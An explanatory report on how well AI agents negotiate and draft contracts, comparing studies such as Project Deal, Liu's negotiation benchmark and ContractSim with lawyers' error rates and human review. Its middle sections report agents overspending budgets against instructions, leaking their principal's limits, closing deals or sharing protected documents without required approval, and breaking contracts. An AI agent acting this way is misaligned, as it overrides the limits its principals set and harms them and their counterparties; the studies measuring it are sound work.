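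Private limits on an AI negotiator's authority don't protect a company from loss if the supplier had no reason to know about them. The limits therefore work best when the supplier knows which terms still need a manager's signature.

The law gives less support to critics of human review. Contract law treats a signature as agreement, however carefully the signer read the document. But where the law imposes a duty of oversight, it often considers more than whether someone signed. The directors in *Van Gorkom* lost even though they had voted. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and Opinion 512 lets lawyers replace some review with evidence that a tool works.

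## How well AI agents negotiate

A company usually has to honour what its agent signs, so it needs to know how often agents make bad deals and whether anyone would notice. A manager can catch some failures by checking the final terms, for example if the bracket contract sets a price of $10.60 when the manufacturer allowed at most $10.40. But if the price is $10.00, the contract doesn't show whether the supplier had reached its limit or would have accepted $9.50.

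### Overspending and selling at a loss

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Buyers had instructions to refuse any price above the budget, and sellers had instructions to refuse any price below cost. In one setting the budget was 20% below the wholesale cost, so the only correct result was no deal.

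Some agents broke these rules. Buyers spent money their users didn't have, and sellers accepted prices below cost. Some buyers offered more than the retail price, which anyone could have paid without negotiating. Other pairs kept bargaining without reaching agreement.

The nine models in the experiment are old now: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, two models from DeepSeek, and two small ones from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the 2026 supply-chain study, is newer. It covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, and measures how often an agent accepted a contract that would lose money for its own side or the other. The rate was 19.2% for the weakest models, 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the flagships.

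The zero is good news, but the agents had an easy version of the task because their instructions contained the formulas for calculating each side's profit. An agent buying real brackets might not know that a cheaper design requires $100,000 of new tooling.

When the costs are known, the software that enforces a mandate can catch both kinds of failure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* calls an automatic profit check essential for the weaker models. A manager who repeats that check by hand adds little, so the case for human approval depends more on failures that software can't detect.

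### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal, run in December 2025 and published in April 2026, is the best evidence on deals that look acceptable but could have been better. The company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco who had things to sell and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style, and their answers became their agents' instructions. For a week the agents posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack without asking the employees for approval.

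Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants learned which only after they had answered a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

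The parallel markets show the price the same item would have fetched with a different agent, which an ordinary seller never sees. Opus sold one employee's broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and letting several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

Most differences were smaller. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each effect was 12% to 13% of the price. Part of this may be due to which trades the Opus agents sought out rather than how well they bargained. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

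The participants saw almost no difference in fairness between deals made by Opus and deals made by Haiku. They rated each deal from 1 to 7, where a rating at either end meant that the deal had favoured one side unfairly and 4 was the midpoint. The average ratings were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's.

These two averages are weaker evidence than they look. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, the ratings from a Haiku buyer who overpaid and a Haiku seller who undercharged would cancel out in the average. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem. Opus users rated their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 52 people finished the survey, so it could have missed a modest real difference.

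### Why one deal cannot reveal a better one

Suppose the owner of the bicycle had been willing to take $30. Haiku's price of $38 is $8 above that minimum, so the owner has good reason to approve the sale. The owner wouldn't know that a different agent would have sold the bicycle for $27 more, because outside an experiment that second negotiation never takes place.

The Project Deal survey showed participants their purchases and sales from all four markets side by side, without revealing which model had made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split consistent with guessing. The 11 were not necessarily wrong, because the agents had bought and sold different things in each market, and someone might reasonably care more about getting a particular book than about saving $3.

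A purchasing manager usually has less to compare than these employees did. A manager who sees a price of $10.00 for a bracket could ask another supplier for a quote, or estimate what the bracket should cost from the price of steel and labour. A company with 1,000 small suppliers could also copy Anthropic's method by randomly assigning one of two models to each supplier and comparing the average prices. This method doesn't work for a single $2 million contract, because there is no average to take, so the company learns less about how well its agent bargains on large contracts, where a bad price costs the most.

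Other failures are invisible because the deals never reach the manager. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale of any seller but closed so few sales that its total profit suffered. A sales manager who approved each of its contracts would see the excellent margins but not the customers who didn't buy. Microsoft also found that agents in its simulated market were biased toward speed. A buyer's agent that takes a quick offer may never compare it with a better one that arrives later, and its manager would see only the accepted offer.

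### What agents don't know about their principals

In Project Deal, an agent bought a man a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. The mistake was obvious from the final terms, but only to him. A colleague who checked the purchase against his budget and written instructions would have approved it. Anthropic notes that the agent had also guessed his taste uncannily well.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how well agents understand the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same ten. For each pair of books, the researchers checked whether the agent and the person preferred the same one.

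The agents matched their person's preferences on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is, but few people would rely on that level of accuracy to choose their books. The agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their participants, so better bargaining would not have helped much.

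Companies face the same problem of unwritten knowledge, which is a reason to let an agent ask questions during the talks.

### The choice of model and the choice of words

After the real trades, Anthropic re-ran each of the book markets dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Earlier results from Project Deal were similar. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, the researchers found a gain of about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less either.

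The agents acted on their instructions. One employee asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled in character throughout, tipping its hat and gazing at the sunset.

Other research found a larger role for instructions. MIT ran an international competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, whose instructions were written by 286 people. "Warmer" agents got better results, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, and the organisers concluded that the strategy in the instructions was a central influence on the outcome. In the supply-chain study, one number in the instructions, the agent's patience, explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. Patience meant how much value the agent believed it would lose with each extra round of talks.

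These results conflict less than they seem to. Telling an agent to be tough may achieve little because the model already bargains about as hard as it can, whereas a higher asking price or more patience changes which offers it will accept. Patience probably has less effect in practice, because a real supplier would have to guess how long the buyer can wait. In the supply-chain study, each agent knew how patient the other was.

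A company can still use this finding, because the agent's patience doesn't have to match the company's. A manufacturer that needs brackets within a month could instruct its agent to bargain as if it had three months. The risk is that the agent holds out too long and the production line stops. The best patience setting in the study depended on the model and whether it was buying or selling.

### Losses from delay and transfers to the other side

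The supply-chain study distinguishes between money that a bad negotiation destroys and money that it transfers to the other side. A buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. A buyer who expects high demand wants the seller to think it is low, because the seller would then ask for less.

The study compares the agents with a theoretical benchmark, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side always makes the offer that serves it best, draws the right conclusions from the other's offers, and knows that the other is doing the same. For example, a seller who receives a small order should consider whether demand is really weak or the buyer is bluffing, and the buyer should choose its order knowing that the seller will consider this. In this equilibrium, the two sides would reach agreement after 1.25 rounds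 on average.

The AI agents took 2.98 rounds. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, and if delay cost nothing, their contracts would have captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. But the study assumed that the gain shrinks with each round, and on that assumption delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of it. To see how this works, suppose the bracket contract could make the two companies $400,000 better off in total and each extra round costs 10% of what remains. Agreement in the third round would then be worth

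$400,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 = $324,000

The paper treats the cost of delay as a stress test, which is sensible because two agents can get through three rounds in under a minute. Delay becomes expensive if the factory is running out of brackets or if every round has to wait for a manager. Some of the extra rounds were also useful. The flagship models took more rounds than the weakest ones (3.25 against 2.75), but their contracts captured 98.9% of the possible gain, compared with 91.0%.

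Weaker models accepted loss-making contracts, which hurt at least one side. A transfer changes how the two sides split the joint gain but not its size. When two agents using the same company's models bargained with each other, the buyer's share of the gain averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

A more capable model gets a larger share than a weaker one from the same company. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the gain and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%. This agrees with Project Deal, where both models came from Anthropic. But the advantage did not hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's flagship model, although highly capable, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to rivals' flagships, while Google's kept 48%. If the joint gain from the bracket deal were $400,000, the supplier would make $108,000 with Alibaba's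 model and $192,000 with Google's. Both contracts would be profitable, so a sales manager would have no reason to refuse either.

So a company can't assume that the most capable model will get it the best terms. It would need to test each model in the role it will play, against the models its suppliers are likely to use, and retest after each update. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that the role also affects the outcome. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal, the effects were nearly equal for buyers and sellers, so this imbalance may come from the older models or from that experiment's rules.

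Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported on 5 December that Yale researchers had run a newer comparison, with 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The university's announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### Giving away the limit

An agent can lose most of the value of a bargain by disclosing too much in a single sentence. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 models on SovereignNegotiation-Bench, where agents negotiate refunds, medical bills and private sales for a simulated person. Anyone can download the models, which were released in 2025 or 2026 and include Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other party follows a fixed program. If the agent reveals its principal's reservation price, the program offers exactly that price and doesn't change its offer.

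Liu measures the result as

surplus = (value of the deal − reservation value) ÷ (best achievable value − reservation value)

so a deal at the principal's limit scores 0 and the best deal available scores 1. A simple rule-based agent that negotiated carefully averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating its limit and changed nothing else, its score fell to zero. The language models revealed the limit in anywhere from 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

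If the bracket agent told the supplier, "We can't go above $10.40," it would probably end up paying $10.40. The mandate allows that price, so an approver who read only the contract would find nothing wrong. Software could catch the disclosure by searching the agent's messages for the number. The company could then use that finding in its next negotiation, but it would be too late to help with this one unless the company was willing to walk away.

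Across all 17 models, the agent broke at least one duty to its principal in 48% of the agreements, such as keeping secrets or getting approval when the instructions required it. In 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model, the agent agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the approval it needed. A signing system could block the unapproved deal, but nobody can take back a document that the other side has already read. Liu tried better instructions and a software check on one model, and neither raised the rate of fully faithful results by much.

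These rates probably overstate the danger from the strongest agents. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and many of them are small. The programmed opponent also exploits every slip, while AI opponents today often fail to use the other side's limit even after learning it.

An agent with a generous spending limit can overpay even if it keeps the limit secret. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were told to get the lowest price possible. A ceiling of $10.40 might therefore lead the manufacturer to overpay for brackets it could have bought for $9.80. An "ask me first" band that starts at $9.90 might reduce this loss.

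### Missing contingencies and broken promises

Most of these experiments end when the parties agree. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also examines what happens after the agreement. In its ContractSim simulation, an AI customer and an AI supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several weeks in which prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

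The agents wrote contracts that benefited both sides when little could go wrong, but struggled when the risks were greater. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models produced contracts that left both sides better off. The agents were beaten by a simple program that opens with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and accepts the first offer that meets it.

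Part of the problem was that agents rarely wrote contingency clauses, which state what happens if circumstances change, unless someone told them to. A contingency clause for the brackets might read:

> **5.3 Steel shortage.** If the Supplier cannot obtain enough steel, it will deliver at least 60% of each month's order, and the Buyer may buy the rest elsewhere.

Without it, the manufacturer could run out of brackets in a shortage and have to argue about whether it may use another supplier. Because the error is an omission, an approver would have to think of a shortage to notice it.

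A person who approves a contract at signing can't know whether the other side will honour it. The AI agents in ContractSim broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, and they kept doing so even when the contracts became easier to fulfil. Telling the agents not to break contracts, or adding institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned significantly less.

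The high figures partly reflect a setting without courts or repeat orders, where breaking a promise was profitable. A real supplier would risk being sued and losing its next contract. The result is still a warning for companies that let their negotiating agent also manage deliveries and payments after signing. An agent told to maximise profit might delay paying a supplier, which would put the company in breach of contract.

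### An AI go-between that proposes a better deal

AI can also help people find value that they would have missed. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes a January 2026 experiment in which 344 people recruited online negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In the control group, each pair's deal was final. In the other group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they had agreed, promised to keep their answers confidential, and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

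Waiting until the parties have agreed makes it safer to be honest. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have a deal, the seller can't use the deadline to raise the price, since the original terms stand unless the buyer agrees to change them. (This protection is weaker for a manufacturer that will bargain with the same supplier again next year.)

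Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. People with the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and also thought their deals were fairer. The proposals mostly added practical terms that people had forgotten, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained anything besides a price, and several of those additions repeated the price or who would own the address.

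Earlier software was much worse at helping negotiators improve an inefficient deal. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study by Johannes Gettinger and colleagues in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. With the older system, people had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote the new contract and people only had to accept or reject it.

The evidence has three weaknesses. The control group had no second conversation, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention, or from hearing that a proposal was good for everyone. The researchers measured how people felt immediately afterwards, not whether the new terms proved useful. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of at most $3, whereas a company would have to trust the go-between with secrets worth far more.

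People may also resist handing more of a negotiation to AI, even when doing so would benefit them. Yang and Nyarko describe another experiment, by Kehang Zhu and colleagues, in which more than 200 participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when an AI agent negotiated for them.

The second proposal is the useful part of the design for a manager who must approve a contract. It is hard to tell from a contract alone whether better terms were possible, but much easier to compare it with a specific alternative. The comparison helps more with missing terms than with price. The go-between changed the price in only two of the 75 pairs, so it would probably not have helped someone who had just sold a bicycle for $38 to a buyer willing to pay $65.

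## Errors in contracts drafted by AI and by lawyers

If a company doesn't let AI draft its contracts, lawyers will draft them, and lawyers make mistakes too. An error rate for AI therefore means little unless it is compared with the error rate of the lawyers whose work it would replace.

### What lawyers get wrong

In 2008 General Motors was repaying a financing deal of about $300 million. JPMorgan acted as agent for the lenders, who had registered claims on some of GM's property in case it didn't pay. GM's law firm, Mayer Brown, prepared the documents to release those claims. A paralegal searched the public records in Delaware and found three filings in JPMorgan's name. The release documents listed all three, although only two belonged to the deal that GM was repaying. The third secured a separate loan of about $1.5 billion, which GM still owed.

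The drafts went to GM, JPMorgan and JPMorgan's law firm, Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, and nobody noticed the error. A Simpson Thacher lawyer replied "Nice job on the documents" and asked for one small wording change. After GM went bankrupt in 2009, its other creditors argued that the large loan had lost its main security. JPMorgan answered that it had never meant to release that security. In *In re Motors Liquidation Co.* (2015), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against JPMorgan because it had approved the filing, regardless of what it had intended the filing to do. The lenders were left with claims on some factory fixtures, which separate filings covered.

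This was a wrong reference, the same kind of error as citing Schedule 4 instead of Schedule 3 in a bracket contract. Any of the reviewers could have found it by looking up the third filing number.

Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* (2026) counted drafting errors in 3,019 contracts that public companies had signed and filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It found 3,661 errors, about 1.2 per contract, and most were minor. Spellbook graded 94 of them as high-risk, meaning that they changed the agreement in a way that substantially hurt at least one party. About one contract in 40 had such an error. One loan agreement gave its borrowing limit as $1,560,000 in words but $1,750,000 in figures. Another imposed a higher interest rate after default but never stated the rate.

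Spellbook counted the errors with its own error-finding software, which it sells, so it gains from a high number. It gives no false-alarm rate. But it ran the software in a cautious mode and counted only errors that could be detected from the filed text. A protection that nobody thought of usually leaves no trace in the text, so the count must miss most errors of omission. Any AI drafting in the recent contracts can't explain much of the count, since contracts filed in 2005–09 had nearly as many errors (1.15 each) as those filed in 2020–24 (1.29).

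Lawyers made serious errors most often in big transactions, where people most want a human in charge. There were 15 serious errors for every 100 agreements to buy notes, a form of company debt, and 12 for every 100 agreements to buy shares or assets, compared with two for every 100 licence and service agreements. Spellbook attributes this to the length of purchase agreements and to lawyers negotiating them clause by clause under pressure, which seems right.

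The human baseline also varies by company. IBM averaged 0.18 errors per contract, while the worst company averaged 3.30. An AI tool that averaged one error per contract would do much better than the worst company but much worse than IBM.

### First drafts

In September 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai published a comparison of lawyers and 13 AI tools on the same 30 drafting tasks. According to LawSites, a legal-technology news site, the lawyers produced a reliable first draft in 56.7% of attempts, and the AI tools averaged 57%. The best lawyer scored 70%. The AI tools ranged from 44% to 73.3%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest.

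The researchers considered a draft "reliable" if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. They assessed drafts using both automated scoring against preset criteria and expert review. A reliable draft was a sound starting point but not necessarily ready to sign.

There were only 30 tasks, so the best tool, Gemini, beat the best lawyer by one draft: 22 (73.3%) to 21 (70%). If the tasks were a random sample of drafting work, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere between about 56% and 86%. The tasks were also fairly small. The lawyers, who worked in companies' legal departments and had ten years' experience on average, needed less than 13 minutes per task. The researchers describe the work as junior- to mid-level.

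Anna Guo and four co-authors ran the study, using tasks from practising attorneys. HumanSignal, a company that evaluated the tools' software platforms for the study, describes LegalBenchmarks.ai as a community project involving more than 500 legal and AI professionals. LawSites names no funder, but the authors had no obvious product to promote. In the study, general-purpose chatbots were slightly more reliable than the specialised legal tools.

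Companies that sell specialised tools tend to report the opposite. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers 3,282 reviews by 11 AI systems and concludes that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions wrong. Ivo announced that its product outperformed Claude for Word in a blind test scored by senior attorneys. Such comparisons predate ChatGPT. In 2018, software from LawGeex scored 94% on five non-disclosure agreements, against an average of 85% for 20 American lawyers, as reported in Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*. Software could therefore already beat the average lawyer on short, standard documents then, but longer work is different.

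### Whole assignments

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe a test modelled on how a large law firm assigns work. The AI system gets an instruction and a client's documents, and must produce finished work that satisfies every item on a checklist written by experts to pass. The tasks cover legal work in general, not just contracts. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, 7.1%.

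By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 14.2% on a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The same model satisfied 93.6% of the individual checklist items. The two figures fit together because small failure rates add up over a long document. If a contract has to meet 30 independent requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 93.6%, the chance that it meets them all is

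0.936³⁰ ≈ 14%

Most of a draft is usable, but almost every draft has something to fix. A manager would therefore be wrong to skip the review because of the 93.6% figure, or to refuse to use the tool because of the 14.2% figure.

These scores measure models against a checklist, not against lawyers, so they don't show that AI does worse. By a similar all-or-nothing standard, 60% of the contracts in Spellbook's count would also fail, even though they had been negotiated and signed.

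The results also change with the version of the test. In a table dated 19 November 2026, Vals AI gives the newer Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 5.00%, with 36 entries ranked above it. A company can't treat either firm's figure as the error rate for its own contracts.

Invented facts have become rare in the strongest systems. Artificial Analysis now gives a score of zero to any work that contains a material hallucination, meaning an invention that affects the result. GPT-6.2 Astra produces 0.03 of these per task, or about one every 33 tasks. Most of the errors reviewers still need to catch are probably more ordinary, such as an overlooked fact or a missing clause.

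*XLaw-JP-27B*, an October 2026 paper on a lightweight open model for Japanese law, suggests that AI follows written terms much better than it spots missing ones. In one test, models wrote a whole contract from a term sheet, a list of the main points agreed, and the grader checked whether the contract implemented each item. The best open model scored 83%. In the other test, models received a single clause from the other side and had to list the risks, suggest negotiating points and rewrite it. The same open model covered 24% of the points in the official commentary, and Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48%. Opus 5.5 was also the grader, including for its own answers. A practising lawyer would probably miss some of the commentary's points too.

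### Knowing contract law

AI compares best with lawyers at explaining the law. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 contracts professors from 14 American law schools to write short answers to 40 questions that a student might ask in office hours. The professors then read pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give to a student.

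The professors who judged the answers preferred the AI's to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. They tended to prefer longer answers, but length and other features of style didn't fully explain the result. The models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, date from 2025. The researchers later used another AI model as the judge, after checking it against the professors' votes. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the professors last.

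Drafting a deal is harder than answering such questions. A student's question includes the relevant facts and covers one issue, but whoever drafts the bracket contract has to work out which issues exist and make thirty clauses work together. An AI system could explain correctly that a liability cap may limit what an indemnity pays, yet still write a cap with no exception for the indemnity because nobody raised the issue. The experiment also had no opposing side, whereas the supplier's lawyers will change the draft in the supplier's favour. Finally, the judges chose the better of two answers, and the better answer could still be wrong.

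Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how best to use such tools in teaching is still an open question. For contracting, the result is most relevant to a manager who wants a clause explained before approving it. Asking an AI system is a reasonable way to get an explanation.

### Four kinds of error

Overall error rates conceal the fact that AI and lawyers are weak at different things. The studies above support only a rough comparison:

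| Error | Example in the bracket contract | AI compared with lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | The price clause cites Schedule 4 instead of Schedule 3 | Not measured |
| Inconsistent definition | "Goods" means brackets in one clause and everything the supplier makes in another | Not measured |
| Missing protection | The liability cap has no exception for the indemnity | AI warns of legal risks more often; finished contracts not compared |
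| Misstated deal | The contract says 9% where the parties agreed 10% | AI makes fewer copying slips, but more errors when details are scattered |

Lawyers regularly sign contracts with wrong references and inconsistent definitions. Spellbook counts both but gives no separate figure for either, and it hasn't run the same count on contracts drafted by AI. That comparison would be the most useful one, and it would be easy to make. AI may well do better than lawyers here, since checking every defined term in a 60-page agreement is tedious for a person. But an AI system that edits one clause can create a conflict with another, and micro1, which helped build a test of contract markup, looks for this failure among others.

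In the high-risk tasks of the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, 83% of drafts from specialised legal tools and 55% of those from general-purpose tools included an explicit warning of a legal risk, though a warning protects the company only if somebody acts on it. The lawyers gave no warnings, even about a penalty clause that New York courts might refuse to enforce. They may have seen the problem but not mentioned it because their job was to write a draft.

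AI-drafted clauses often leave out protections. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models draft almost 9,000 individual clauses. Each clause got a score from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (dangerous) on nine qualities, such as legal soundness and completeness, and its overall grade was the worst of the nine. A clause with eight 1s and one 4 therefore gets a 4, even though its average is 1.33. This is the right way to grade a contract, because good grammar doesn't make up for an unenforceable indemnity.

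About 24% of the clauses were rated ready to use, and 23% were rated problematic or potentially unenforceable. In contracts between businesses, even the best of the four models, GPT-5.4 Nano, had a serious defect in 14.7% of its clauses. Liability caps and indemnities were among the worst clauses. One cap limited a provider's liability to the fees paid and made no exception for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property.

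Stronger models would presumably do better, and these rates are probably higher than in everyday use because each prompt targeted a known weakness. Three AI models did most of the grading, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had also drafted some of the clauses. People checked about a tenth of the results. No lawyers drafted the same clauses, so the study can't show that AI omits more than lawyers do. Such a cap also may not be a defect, since a provider's lawyer might leave out the exceptions on purpose, and the customer's lawyer would then have to ask for them.

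A contract can also be complete and consistent but misstate what the parties agreed. In one LegalBenchmarks.ai task, every AI tool correctly copied a 10% penalty into the contract, while one lawyer wrote 9%. In another, the details were spread over a template, a term sheet, emails and a screenshot. The human lawyer got the company's details complete, while every AI draft had something missing or wrong. Newer models read images much better, so they may no longer make that mistake. The lawyers were also better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding needless concessions, and these skills matter more for the bracket contract than reading screenshots does.

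### The same error in a thousand contracts

Two drafters can have the same average error rate but expose a company to very different losses. Suppose the manufacturer signs 1,000 supply contracts a year and wants each to cap price rises at 5%. If its lawyers forget the cap in 1% of contracts, about ten will lack it. Now suppose the company uses an AI tool that writes the price clause the same way every time, and there is a 1% chance that its version has no cap. The expected number of contracts without a cap is still ten a year, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

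If steel then rises by 20% and prices follow, each contract without a cap costs an extra $7,500. The lawyers' slips cost the company $75,000 in total, while the tool's error costs $7.5 million, all in the same year.

Real language models vary their wording, so the contrast is usually less stark, but their weaknesses do recur. Narayanan and Singh found the same patterns within each type of clause, such as overly broad liability exclusions. A slant can recur as well. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, GPT-4 Turbo gave individual tenants lower renegotiation scores, a pattern that would be visible only across many leases because the scores would look like ordinary advice in any one of them.

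A repeated error is easier to find, which partly offsets the danger. If 1% of contracts lack the cap, a random sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. If every contract lacks it, an auditor reading the sample has 20 opportunities to notice. But an auditor who doesn't know that the clause needs a cap will miss the error all 20 times.

Fixing the tool does not correct the contracts already signed. Other companies may use the same tool, and a rise in the price of steel would then cause losses for all of them at once, and for any insurer that had covered those losses on the assumption that such mistakes happen independently.

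Lawyers can produce the same problem by copying from one another. For decades, they included a clause in government bonds promising that the debt would rank equally with the government's other debts, without agreeing on what this required. In *NML Capital v. Argentina* (2012), the Second Circuit held that Argentina had broken this promise by paying investors who had accepted reduced terms while refusing to pay those who hadn't. Many other governments had issued bonds with similar wording. They could rewrite the clause in new bonds, but they needed the bondholders' consent to change it in old ones.

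## Whether reviewers catch errors in AI-assisted legal work

A company that has a manager approve AI-drafted contracts needs to know what share of the errors the manager catches. The obvious way to measure this is to plant errors in such contracts and count how many the reviewing lawyers find. No published experiment appears to have done so with commercial contracts.

Court records show that errors get past lawyers. Law Gazette (2026) reports that a database kept by the data scientist Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 court cases involving AI-invented material by 9 June 2026. But nobody counts the invented material that lawyers remove before filing, so the database can't show how often they miss it. It also covers the kind of error that is easiest to confirm, since a cited case can be looked up.

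The closest experiments involve law students working with AI, people solving puzzles with an unreliable chatbot, and doctors checking AI-written messages. Most of them measure whether AI improves a person's work, not whether the person removes the AI's errors. Suppose a lawyer drafting alone gets 10 clauses in 100 wrong, and an AI tool gets 4 wrong. If the lawyer signs the tool's draft without reading it, errors fall from 10 to 4 even though the lawyer caught none of the tool's errors.

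### Law students who work with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis, in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), which reports an earlier experiment with law exams, found that GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and that the effect depended heavily on how good the student was to begin with.

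Later tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem in steps. The trial involved 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Each student did legal tasks with one of the tools or with no AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant productivity gains ranging from 50% to 130%. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent AI, provided free access but no money.

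Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts and sources in the students' work. This is reassuring for a client, but it doesn't show whether the students caught errors. The tool may have invented very little, or it may have invented a fair amount that the students removed. A company that wanted to rely on its reviewers would need to know which, and it could find out by saving the tool's raw output and comparing it with what the reviewer sends on.

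The form of the help also matters. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 law students analyse complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw passages that AI had highlighted, some saw both, and some saw neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. (Two of the four authors work for Thomson Reuters, whose products include legal software.)

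The result is a small point against the one-page summaries that some companies give to the people who approve contracts. Highlighting leads people to read parts of the contract itself, which they may skip if they have a summary. But the experiment measured how well students worked with the highlighting they got. It didn't test what happens when the software fails to mark something important. If the software left the price-adjustment clause in the bracket contract unmarked, a hurried manager might never read it.

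Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints. When the software shaded the words that had most influenced a summary, the time per document fell from 148 seconds to 83. The employees also said they trusted the summaries more, but these changes are an improvement only if they still find the mistakes.

### Letting AI revise a good draft

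In the Minnesota trial of April 2026, four University of Minnesota Law School professors recruited about 100 upper-level students for an assignment with several stages, according to the school's *Research Insights*. The students had to combine legal sources, apply them to a client's problem, and then revise their memo. One group used AI at key stages, and the other did most of the work without it.

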